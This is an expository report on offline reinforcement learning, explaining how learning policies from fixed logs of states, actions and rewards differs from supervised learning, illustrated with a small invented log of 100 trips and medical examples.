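# Learning from recorded behaviour without exploration: how it differs from supervised learning

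## What does it mean to learn from recorded behaviour?

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions. The record holds the circumstances of each decision, what someone did, and what followed. The program cannot add to the record by trying an action and seeing where it leads, but it must still produce a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible when used. Offline RL therefore combines the goal of reinforcement learning with the fixed dataset of supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning.

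### Learning from correct answers

In supervised learning each example pairs an input with the correct output, or label: an X-ray with a diagnosis, say, or a photograph with the word "cat". The program fits a function f that turns inputs into predictions. A loss measures how far a prediction lies from the label. For categories it might be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for quantities, the squared difference. Training adjusts f to make the average loss over the n examples small:

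(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a program will do well on new ones, because it could have memorised the examples. Practitioners therefore set aside part of the data before training, as a held-out test set, and compute the average loss there. If a program mislabels 30 of 1,000 test photographs, its developer can expect an error rate of about 3% on new photographs from the same source, but the estimate may not hold for photographs from elsewhere. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in their influential tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that many machine learning tools assume independent examples from one unchanging distribution. Where this assumption holds, a developer can compare two programs and estimate how well each will do before anyone relies on either.

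### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning concerns sequences of decisions in which each decision affects the circumstances of the next. At every step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a number r (the reward) and arrives at a new state s′. In the examples from *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), the state might be a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs, and the action a motor command or a treatment. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

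A hospital study illustrates these terms. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked when hospital patients who need extra oxygen should receive loop diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. They divided the records of 36,570 hospitalisations into windows, most of them a day long, and condensed 243 numbers about the patient in each window into one of 60 states. The action was whether to give a loop diuretic in that window. The reward was 0 until the end of the stay or the eighth day, whichever came first, and then +100 if the patient left hospital alive or −100 if the patient died.

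A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A doctor who prescribes the drug to four in five patients of a certain kind is following a policy, whether or not anyone has written it down. One complete run, such as a hospital stay, is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The horizon is the number of decisions over which consequences count. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards weigh less:

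return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The choice of γ can greatly change how much distant rewards count. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to start a second blood-pressure drug in patients with a life-threatening infection. They treated each hour as a decision, for up to 120 hours, and set γ at 0.99, so a reward 120 hours away weighs about 30% as much as the same reward now. They also tried 0.90 as a check, which reduces that weight to about three millionths. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, accordingly links discount factors near 1 with long-term results such as mortality, and factors near 0 with short-term changes in physiology.

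Neither group's hospital records included a reward, so each group had to choose one. Lee and colleagues used only survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and the dose of the first drug, each with its own weight. Both choices are defensible, but the best policy under one reward may not be best under the other. The rest of this report takes the reward as given, but a policy with a high return is good only to the extent that the reward measures what people care about.

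### Action values and the backup

Rewards arrive one at a time, while a learner needs to know what an action is worth in the long run. The action value, Q(s,a), supplies that number: it is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Anyone who knew the action values of the best possible policy would also know how to act, since it would be enough to pick the action with the highest Q in each state. Those values satisfy an equation that most of the methods in this field use in some form:

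Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If the reward or the next state is random, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible outcomes. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation.

The same equation can be used to learn the values of actions. A backup sets an action's value to its reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Suppose an action earns 2 and leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ at 0.9, the backup gives the first action a value of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. Nothing follows the last action of an episode, so its value is its reward. Repeated backups carry that information towards the start, one decision at a time.

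Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do this from a record alone, using a procedure called fitted Q iteration. Each data point is a four-tuple of state, action, reward and next state. In the first round, an ordinary supervised method learns to predict the reward from the state and the action. In the second, the program replaces each target with the reward plus γ times the highest value that the first-round function gives to any action in the next state, then fits a new function to those targets. The third round uses the second-round function in the same way, and after N rounds the estimates take N decisions into account. Ernst and colleagues used ensembles of regression trees, but the procedure works with any regression method. Each round is a supervised learning problem, except that from the second round on, the targets are partly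 the program's own earlier estimates.

### Three ways to come by the data

Fitted Q iteration starts from a set of four-tuples and works the same way however they were collected. In the rest of the subject, the origin of the data matters. The main settings of reinforcement learning differ in how much the learner can explore, which means taking actions to find out what they lead to.

An online learner runs its current policy, observes the results, improves the policy and runs it again. Its data always come from its own recent behaviour, and when the effect of an action is uncertain, it can try the action and observe what happens.

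Off-policy learning relaxes the first of these conditions. The learner uses experience produced by other policies, typically its own earlier versions, and stores this experience in a replay buffer. This keeps old experience useful for longer. In the classic form, however, each new version of the policy still collects experience and adds it to the buffer.

In offline RL the store is complete before training starts, and the learner has no contact with the world until somebody deploys the finished policy. The change from the previous setting is small in principle. Levine and colleagues explain that one can take Q-learning (a standard off-policy method that uses the backup above), fill its buffer with existing data and set the number of newly collected steps to zero. They also warn that methods converted in this way often fail to learn well. Liu summarises the reason in the course notes *Offline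 Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that still collects data will act on its mistaken estimates and discover the mistake, whereas an offline learner receives no such correction.

In this last setting, the fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states is called the log. The logging policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log; much of the literature calls it the "behaviour policy". *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random action, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained programs among the possible sources. Researchers often don't know the logging policy exactly and have to estimate it, as Lee and colleagues did by averaging what the clinicians had done in each state. The support of the log is the set of state-action pairs that have non-zero probability under the logging policy.

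A log can contain different choices even if nobody was exploring. Kalimouttou and colleagues derived their rule from the records of 3,608 patients, and doctors gave vasopressin to 908 of them. The data include both giving and withholding the drug because patients differ and practice is inconsistent. A large part of the subject is how far such accidental variety can substitute for deliberate trials.

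The simplest way to learn from a log is behavioural cloning, or cloning, which ignores the rewards. It treats each logged action as the label for its state and applies supervised learning. The resulting policy imitates whoever produced the log, including their faults. Offline RL also uses the rewards, but the log contains rewards only for the actions that someone took.

### From batch learning to offline RL

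Learning from a fixed set of transitions developed in the 2000s under the name batch reinforcement learning. Ernst and colleagues contrasted their "batch mode" with on-line learning and made no assumption about where the transitions came from. Many studies of that period nevertheless used data from uniformly random actions, which was convenient because random behaviour eventually tries everything. Some also collected more data from the system between rounds of training, so later authors distinguished "pure" from "growing" batches. Because "batch" also means the portion of data that a training procedure uses at one time, Levine and colleagues chose "offline" in 2020 to avoid confusion. By then, deep neural networks had made very large logs useful. The new name has largely prevailed, although the 2026 thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* still explains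 the difference.

The appeal of learning from recorded behaviour is clearest in medicine, where hospitals already hold the treatment histories of many thousands of patients and no clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on new ones. Driving poses a similar problem, with more complicated states. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025), the state combines images from several cameras with the car's speed and steering angle.

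With robots, the obstacle is more often cost than danger. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose robot model that the company Physical Intelligence first trained with offline RL on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robots then collected more data on particular tasks, such as making espresso and folding laundry, so the later stages fit the older term "growing batch". *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) addresses a harder and probably more typical case, in which robots in service accumulate successes, half-finished attempts and failures, and the learner must use these without human corrections or exploratory trials.

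Recommendation services have plenty of logs, but online trials cost them money, as *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) notes. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) argues that a system that optimises for the next click may do worse over a whole visit than one that plans several suggestions together. The gains in live use can be small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method YouTube's recommender used to learn from logged choices, and the reported changes in watch time were less than one per cent.

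### A log of 100 trips

Real logs are too large to check by hand, so the running example is a small invented one. It records 100 trips through a network with two starting points, A and B, and a junction, M. A traveller at A can "enter", which leads to M for no reward, or "quit", which ends the trip for a reward of 3. A traveller at B always goes to M, also for no reward. The actions at M are "slow", "fast" and "untried", which never appears in the log. Each of them ends the trip. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and each trip has at most two decisions.

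| Trips | Start | First action | Reward | Action at M | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | enter | 0 | slow | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | A | quit | 3 | none (trip over) | – | 3 |
| 10 | B | go to M | 0 | fast | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | – | – | – | untried | not in the log | not in the log |

M is the same state however a traveller reached it. A trip through M supplies two four-tuples, such as (A, enter, 0, M) followed by (M, slow, 1, end), and a trip that quits at A supplies one. The log therefore contains 160 four-tuples. It has no labels, so no entry marks "enter" or "quit" as the correct choice at A. It also has no entries for "untried".

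Of the 100 trips, 90 began at A. Fifty of those earned 1 and forty earned 3, so the mean logged return from A is

(50 × 1 + 40 × 3) / 90 = 170 / 90 ≈ 1.89

In this log, no traveller who set out from A earned more than 3. What should a learner do from A if it must commit to a policy without making any more trips?

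## What does a recorded reward leave out that a correct label supplies?

The best action from A would be easy to learn if someone who knew the network had written the correct action beside every state in the log. A supervised learner could fit those labels, and a held-out part of the log would show how often it got them right. The log contains rewards instead, and rewards lack some of the properties that supervised learning relies on.

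### A reward scores one action

If a photograph has the label "cat", the label determines the loss for every possible answer, so one held-out set is enough to compare any number of programs, including ones that nobody has written yet.

A logged reward covers only the action taken. If a website shows a visitor an advertisement, its owner finds out whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives this example and a medical one, in which a doctor sees how a patient fares on one treatment but not how the same patient would have fared on another. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008) treats such rewards as labels with most of the entries missing. A single reward also does not show whether the action was a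 good one. Going slow at M earns 1, which looks poor only because other travellers went fast and earned 10.

If nobody tried the alternative, the log has nothing to compare. Imagine two versions of the network that differ only in what "untried" pays at M: 20 in one world and −20 in the other. No logged traveller took this action, so both worlds produce the same log. A learning algorithm has only the log to go on and must return the same policy in both. (If it uses random numbers, it returns each policy with the same probability in both.)

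Let p be the probability that the learned policy takes "untried" at M. In the first world, "untried" is the best action and the next best has a reward of 10, so the policy loses at least 10(1 − p) relative to the best action. In the second world, "fast" is best, and the policy loses at least 30p. The larger of these two minimum losses is smallest when p is 1/4, where both are 7.5. Every algorithm therefore loses at least 7.5 per visit to M in one of the two worlds. Neither more computation nor more trips by travellers who behave in the same way would lower this minimum. An algorithm can still follow a rule such as "avoid whatever is missing from the log", which may be sensible, but the justification for the rule has to come from outside the log.

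Researchers usually rule this situation out by assuming overlap. A logging policy μ overlaps with a policy π if it gives some probability to everything that π might do:

if π(a|s) > 0, then μ(a|s) > 0

Dudík and colleagues need this overlap condition to estimate the value of π without systematic error. The same log can meet it for some policies and not for others. The log of 100 trips meets it for a policy that always goes fast at M, even though only ten travellers did so, but not for any policy that ever takes "untried". Overlap is also a weak requirement, because an action with a probability of one in a million satisfies it but will still be absent from most logs.

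Some logs lack even a reward for each action. They may record only whether a task succeeded or a patient recovered, so the learner cannot tell from a failure which step was at fault. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies learners that see only one noisy total reward per episode. To come within ε of the best policy over H decisions, such a learner can need on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, even if every action has a predictable result and the log covers the best policy well. If an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of episodes needed can grow as 2^H, which is about a million for 20 steps.

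### A policy's actions determine its later inputs

A program's label for one test photograph doesn't affect which photograph it receives next, but in a sequence of decisions, the next input depends on the last action. For example, 60 of the 100 logged trips pass through M, but all 100 would if every traveller at A entered, and only the ten from B would if every traveller at A quit. A held-out part of the log has the same mixture of states as the rest, whichever policy a developer tests on it.

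Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out what this means for cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. A clone of a good driver that chooses a wrong action in 1% of steps, measured on the states the driver visits, is very accurate by the standards of supervised learning. If the errors are independent, however, the probability of 100 correct steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the clone has a 63% chance of departing from the driver's course at least once in those 100 steps.

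After the clone's first mistake, the 1% error rate no longer applies, because the car may be closer to the kerb than the driver ever took it, and nobody has measured the clone's accuracy there. In the worst case, the clone never recovers and makes a mistake at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes over the 100 steps is then about 37, whereas a classifier with the same error rate would average one mistake on 100 separate photographs.

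The classic bound generalises this reasoning. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the clone's error rate on the demonstrator's states. There are T opportunities to depart, each with a probability of at most about ε, and a departure can spoil at most T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows:

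cost of the clone ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the possible damage, while in ordinary classification it would only double the expected number of mistakes. The bound is tight, because in some problems the damage does grow with the square of the task's length.

Ross and colleagues cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. A second error can cancel the first and put the program back on course, but their formula still gives about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps for an error rate of 1%.

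Levine and colleagues treat the result as a warning about offline RL, because the clone in this analysis still drifts even though it receives the best action for every logged state, which an offline learner does not. To do better than the logging policy, an offline learner must also deliberately choose different actions, since a policy that always chose the same ones would earn the same reward.

### How badly do errors compound?

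For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the problem came from how earlier work measured error. They trained clones with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the logged action. This is already the usual loss in practice, including for training language models.

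Their proof counts whole episodes where the older one counted steps. Until the first step at which the clone and the demonstrator choose differently, they pass through the same states. The probability that they disagree somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so the change in the distribution of states drops out of the calculation. An episode with a disagreement costs at most R, the range of the total reward. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the demonstrator's policy is among the |Π| candidates, then with probability 1 − δ

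shortfall ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of logged episodes. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 episodes and δ at 5%, the shortfall is below 1% of R. The length of the episodes does not appear in the formula. It matters only through R, which stays fixed if an episode simply succeeds or fails, and grows in proportion to the length if each step can earn up to 1.

The arithmetic of the 1% clone is still correct, but Foster and colleagues dropped the assumption that a clone's error rate stays at 1% as episodes get longer. If the same rule applies at every step, a longer episode contains more examples of that rule, so the error rate per step can fall. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with episode length once they put the rewards on a common scale.

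When rewards come at every step, the error again grows quadratically with the number of steps if the policy class has a separate rule for each step, so that nothing learned at one step helps at another. The same happens if the demonstrator acts partly at random. The theorem also offers little when the learner is meant to depart from the logged behaviour, because its guarantee depends on the learner rarely disagreeing with the demonstrator.

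Continuous actions cause a different difficulty. A clone that chooses a steering angle will almost never match the demonstrator's angle exactly, so counting disagreements is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the clone's errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably and small disturbances die away by themselves.

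The proof again compares two worlds. Each has its own physical system and its own demonstrator, who keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other one. The demonstrations are not enough to tell the worlds apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would not reproduce what the demonstrator does. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrator well must therefore destabilise one of the systems, where small errors then grow. Because the argument concerns the information in the data, it covers offline RL as well as cloning. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random inputs, or no input, did worse than the learned policies at first but better than all of them in the end.

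Their result has exceptions. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual course. More complicated policies can also avoid the bound, for instance by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking). But if the system itself is unstable, there are cases that no method can handle from demonstrations alone.

Most logs of mediocre behaviour also violate the assumption that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who slips with probability η at each step, and a learner that tries to match what the expert would do without slips. Even if the learner knows how often and in what way the expert slips, the number of episodes it needs can grow as 1/(1 − η)^H, the inverse of the chance that an episode of H steps contains no slip. At a slip rate of 5% over 100 steps,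 only about one episode in 170 has none. The learner in this model sees no rewards, so the result does not apply directly to offline RL, but it shows how much the favourable theorem for cloning depends on good demonstrations.

Evidence from robotics suggests that compounding error is real but often secondary. Nearly all large robot policies now use action chunking, which means they commit to several actions at a time. One popular explanation for its success was that fewer separate decisions leave fewer chances to drift. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time, but based it on an observation from several steps earlier, did as well as chunking or better. Part of the reason is that the demonstrators'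 actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps before. Using older observations also reduced compounding error, so the drift explanation was partly right. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that compounding error mattered considerably with only 100 demonstrations, and much less with moderate or large numbers. The quadratic bound is best read as a worst case that developers should check for, since a high score on held-out states cannot rule it out.

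### The target depends on later choices

The label "cat" stays correct whatever the program does with the next photograph. An action's value has no such independence. All fifty travellers who entered from A finished with a return of 1, and it would be natural to attach this 1 to "enter" as its label. But 1 is the value of entering and then going slow. Consider a policy that keeps to the overall proportions in the log at M, slow in 50 visits out of 60 and fast in 10. Under that policy "enter" is worth

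(50 × 1 + 10 × 10) / 60 = 2.5

In both cases, the logged entry for "enter" records no reward and a next state of M. As a learner improves its choices at M, the correct value of "enter" changes, although the log stays the same.

A learner could avoid moving targets by using the logged returns as fixed labels, but it would then learn the value of the old behaviour. Most methods use the backup instead, so errors in the next state's estimated value carry into the target. If γ is 0.9 and the learner overrates the next state by 5, the target for the preceding action is 4.5 too high. A test on held-out entries will not reveal this error, because their targets contain it too. The backup also takes the highest estimate in the next state, so an inflated value for an action missing from the log can spread to actions that the log covers well.

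These self-made targets do not explain all of the difficulty. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with pairs of identically built programs that learned Atari games. The active program in each pair played the game and learned from the results. The passive one trained on the same data in the same order but never chose an action during training. The passive programs generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been sufficient for the active ones.

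The researchers then gave each passive program the targets that its active partner had computed, so both learned from the same inputs and targets, as in supervised learning with a shared set of labels. The passive programs stopped overestimating relative to their partners, but they still failed to learn to play well in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that self-made targets worsen the problem but do not cause it. The main problem was that the network wrongly estimated the value of actions that the active program had seldom taken. Consistent with this, the passive programs came closer to their partners' performance when the active ones acted at random more often.

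### Hidden reasons for acting

A log can be misleading as well as incomplete if whoever produced it acted on information that nobody recorded. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases of a disease. A drug raises survival from 50% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors reasonably give it to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild.

| Patients | Given the drug | Survivors | Not given the drug | Survivors |
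|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe | 900 | 540 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 mild | 100 | 95 | 900 | 810 |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 860 (86%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet patients who received it died more than twice as often. If the data include how severe each case was, a learner can compare patients of similar severity and will find the benefit. If the doctors judged severity but did not record it, the learner has only the bottom row and will estimate that the drug lowers survival by 22.5 percentage points.

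In this example, a learner that uses the rewards does worse than one that ignores them. The doctors save 74.75% of their patients. A clone that ignores the rewards and cannot see severity gives the drug to a random half of the patients and saves 73.75%. A learner that maximises the recorded reward withholds the drug from everybody and saves 70%. The best policy is to treat everybody, which would save 77.5%.

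Recording more patients would not correct the mistake. If severity is not recorded, the same log could also come from a world where severity makes no difference and the drug really does reduce survival from 86% to 63.5%. The two versions of "untried" also produced identical logs, but here the log contains plenty of examples of both actions, so overlap alone does not solve the problem.

Supervised prediction can be accurate despite a hidden cause of this kind. For an insurer forecasting which patients will survive, the prescription is a useful clue to severity, and the forecast of 63.5% for treated patients is accurate as long as doctors keep prescribing the same way. The forecast fails once somebody uses it to decide who should get the drug, because the prescription then no longer reflects the doctor's judgement. Economists have long dealt with this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning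 For Economics* points out that people's recorded choices are often correlated with unrecorded causes of the outcome, whereas reinforcement learning developed around simulators in which the researcher controls everything.

Methods for learning from logs therefore need a further assumption, which many papers make without much discussion. Given the recorded history, the choice of action must carry no additional information about how each possible action would have turned out. Dudík and colleagues assume this in their model, where the reward may depend on the recorded context and the action, but not on anything else that influenced the choice. The log cannot confirm this assumption. The hospital study of diuretics used so many measurements that it is less likely to have missed something important, but two patients in the same condensed state may still have differed in ways their doctors noticed.

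Randomising the actions removes the doubt, because a patient's unrecorded condition cannot affect who gets the drug if a random draw decides it. The odds do not have to be even. Doctors could give each severe patient a nine in ten chance of getting the drug, provided that the log records severity and the draw decides each case. Logs from computer programs are often safe for a related reason. If a program chose its actions using only inputs stored in the log, no unrecorded information affected the choice.

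The log of 100 trips shows that any traveller who chooses "fast" at M should earn a reward of 10 only if we assume that M is the same state however a traveller reached it. Every traveller in the log who went fast there came from B. If travellers from B had better vehicles, the reward of 10 might be available only to them, and the log would be exactly the same.

### When the problem reduces to supervised learning

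These difficulties largely disappear when each episode has one decision, the logging policy tries every action in every state, and the log records the probability of each choice. With only one decision, there are no later inputs for the action to change and no later choices to affect its value. If the recorded probabilities depend only on the recorded state, the choice also didn't depend on anything unrecorded. The remaining difficulty is that each reward covers only one action, and reweighting handles this.

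Beygelzimer and Langford describe a simple version in which each logged decision becomes a training example for an ordinary classifier. The state is the input, the logged action is the label, and the example has a weight of r/p, where r is the reward and p is the logging policy's probability of choosing that action. Actions that the logging policy rarely chose appear in few examples, and dividing by p makes up for this. Statisticians use the same idea to estimate the value of a policy from a log.

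The hospital example shows the effect if the log records severity and a random draw decided each prescription. Survival counts as a reward of 1 and death as 0. Among severe patients, the examples labelled "drug" have a total weight of 540/0.9 = 600, and those labelled "no drug" have 50/0.1 = 500. Among mild patients, the totals are 95/0.1 = 950 and 810/0.9 = 900. Each total is the number of patients who would have survived if all 1,000 in that group had received that treatment. A classifier that minimises the weighted error will therefore prescribe the drug to both groups, which is correct.

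Even here, a reward still provides less information than a label. The 50 survivors among the untreated severe patients stand for 500, so one more chance recovery would add 10 to the total. Beygelzimer and Langford also found a limit that does not depend on chance. Their method turns the log into a series of two-way classification problems, and counts a low reward for one action as evidence for the other. They measure its performance by regret, the gap between the result achieved and the best possible result. With k actions, the final policy's regret is at most k − 1 times the classifier's, and they proved that no conversion into two-way classification can guarantee a smaller factor. With two actions, the policy's regret is therefore no larger than the classifier's. With ten advertisements the factor is 9, so a classifier whose error rate is within 1% of the best possible could still lead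 to a policy that loses 9% of the maximum reward.

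## How can a learner do better than the behaviour it was given?

In the log of 100 trips, those from A earned 1.89 on average and never more than 3, but the log contains enough information to find a route from A that earns 10. Whether a learner finds that route depends on how it uses the rewards. The methods in the table range from cloning, which ignores the rewards, to repeated backups, which trace the consequences of each decision.

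| Method | Use of rewards | Choice at A | Expected return from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | none | enter in 5 trips out of 9 | 2.72 |
| Cloning the top tenth of all trips | ranks whole trips | no data | undefined |
| Cloning the best trips from A | ranks trips with the same start | quit | 3 |
| Return-conditioned cloning, asked for 3 | treats the return as an input | quit | 3 |
| One step of improvement | values actions under the logging policy | quit | 3 |
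| Repeated backups | values actions under the improved policy | enter, then go fast | 10 |

### Cloning without rewards

A clone learns the logged proportions in each state. At A it enters in 50 trips out of 90. At M it goes slow in 50 visits out of 60 and fast in the other 10, because a clone that sees only the present state cannot tell who came from where. A visit to M is then worth 2.5, and the expected return from A is

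(50/90) × 2.5 + (40/90) × 3 ≈ 2.72

This is well above 1.89, but only because travellers from B now do worse. In the log they all went fast and earned 10, whereas under the clone they earn 2.5. Averaged over all 100 starts, the clone earns 2.7, the same as the logged travellers, because a clone that matches the logged proportions in every state takes each action as often as they did. If the clone's choices also depend on where the trip began, it earns 1.89 from A and 10 from B, as they did.

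A clone can beat all of its teachers if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a task has 50 yes-or-no decisions, each correct answer earns a point, and wrong answers don't affect later decisions. Each teacher answers correctly 80% of the time, averaging 40 points. Only about one episode in 70,000 is perfect, so a log of 1,000 episodes, one from each teacher, almost certainly contains none. A clone that draws its answers in the logged proportions also averages 40, but one that always gives the most common answer scores 50, because about 800 of the 1,000 teachers got each question right. Errors in continuous actions can also average out. If drivers' steering angles scatter evenly around the correct one, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their mean, which is the correct angle.

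Such a clone can outdo every episode in its log without comparing the consequences of any two actions, but only if the majority is right. In the log of 100 trips, the most common action is "enter" at A and "slow" at M, and a clone that takes both gets a return of 1, the lowest in the log. The clone also copies mistakes that its teachers share. Averaging the teachers' actions can produce an action worse than any of theirs. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a clone that averages their actions hits it. When mistakes affect what comes next, few teachers reach the later states of a good run, so the most common action in those states may be based on only a handful of examples.

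### Keeping the best episodes

The simplest way to use rewards is to rank the episodes by return, discard the worse ones and clone the rest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this filtered cloning as a baseline for their own method in *Decision Transformer*.

The top tenth of the 100 trips is the ten from B. None of them passes through A, so the filtered log gives no guidance there. The filter has selected for a favourable start. In a hospital, it might keep the patients who arrived least ill, whatever their doctors did. Ranking trips only against others with the same start removes this problem. The best trips from A are then the forty that quit, and a clone of them earns 3.

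Keeping the top half of all trips would also have worked here, since that half consists of the ten trips from B and the forty that quit. The result depends on the fraction kept. Chen and colleagues point out that the only way to choose the best fraction is to try out the resulting policies, but an offline learner cannot do this.

Filtering is still hard to beat when data are plentiful. Chen and colleagues tested it on eight logs from simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is an expert. Cloning the top tenth scored 56.7 on average, compared with 39.5 for cloning everything and 43.5 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline RL method that combines backups with deliberately low value estimates. With little data, discarding nine tenths of it hurts performance. On a small log from the Atari game Breakout, where 100 is a professional player's score,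 cloning the top tenth scored 28.5, compared with 138.9 for cloning everything.

### One step of improvement

A filter gives every action in an episode the same credit. Action values are more precise because they distinguish a good decision from the bad ones around it. One-step improvement estimates the logging policy's action values, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values.

At M, this favours "fast" over "slow" by 10 to 1. At A, "quit" is worth 3. "Enter" is worth 1 if the learner averages the returns of only the travellers who chose it, or 2.5 if it averages over everyone who passed through M. Both are less than 3, so the learner quits. The new policy earns 3 from A and 10 from B, an average of 3.7 over the 100 starts, compared with 2.7 in the log.

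This is an improvement, but the low value of "enter" was based on most travellers going slow at M, and the new policy never goes slow there. Under the new policy, "enter" is worth 10, so evaluating that policy and then improving it a second time would change the choice at A.

In practice, the shift is usually gradual. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, clone mediocre behaviour from many tasks but give better actions more weight. For a single task, the policy π maximises

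Σ exp(A(s,a)/η) log π(a|s)

over the logged states and actions. Here A(s,a) is the advantage, the value of the action minus the average value of what the logging policy does in that state. A small η moves the policy far towards the better actions, and a large one keeps it near the logged proportions. Dong and colleagues prove that the new policy is better than the logging policy when the advantages are small. With large advantages the guarantee can fail, because the new policy may visit states in quite different proportions from those in the log.

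With η at 1 under this rule, the learner in the running example goes fast at M almost always and enters at A in 43% of trips, down from 56%. It earns about 6.0 from A, twice as much as a learner that switches fully to "quit". Entering less often was the wrong change, and the learner does well only because the change was small.

### Stitching

Repeated backups carry on where one-step improvement stops. In the first round of fitted Q iteration, "quit" is worth 3, "slow" 1, "fast" 10 and "enter" 0, its immediate reward. In the second round, the learner adds the best value available at M:

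Q(A, enter) = 0 + max(1, 10) = 10

The maximum here covers only the two actions in the log, not "untried". The learner now enters at A, goes fast at M and earns 10.

No logged trip follows this route. Its first half comes from fifty trips that earned 1, and its second half from ten trips that began elsewhere. Joining parts of different episodes into a better course than any single episode shows is called stitching. It requires a state that the episodes share, a record of each part, and a way to pass the value of the second part back to the first, but it doesn't require a good episode from the starting point. Poor episodes can be essential. Here, the fifty worst trips, which a filter would discard first, contain the only evidence that "enter" leads to M.

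The join also relies on the earlier assumption that M is the same state for travellers from A as for those from B.

### Asking for a high return

Backups are difficult to run with neural networks, whose errors can feed into their own targets. This has prompted a search for methods that improve on the log through supervised learning alone. The most popular is return-conditioned supervised learning, which turns the return into an input. For each logged decision, the program computes the return-to-go g, the sum of the rewards from that point to the end of the episode. It then trains a policy to predict the action from the state and this number, by minimising

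−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, gₜ)

Every episode, however bad, is a correct example of how to get the return it got. To use the policy, the user chooses a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

Chen and colleagues built their Decision Transformer on this idea. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and treats an episode as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions. The network takes the most recent steps as input (20 to 50 in most of the experiments) and predicts the next action. Its average score on nine logs from three simulated walking robots was 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for cloning.

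The method has a clear advantage when rewards come late. In one test, a program had to pick up a key, cross an empty room and open a door, and was rewarded only at the door. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. CQL's backups had to carry the reward through every intermediate step, while the Decision Transformer's return-to-go connected it directly to the key. Cloning only the successful episodes worked just as well, at 95.1%, so knowing which episodes succeeded was enough to gain this advantage over CQL.

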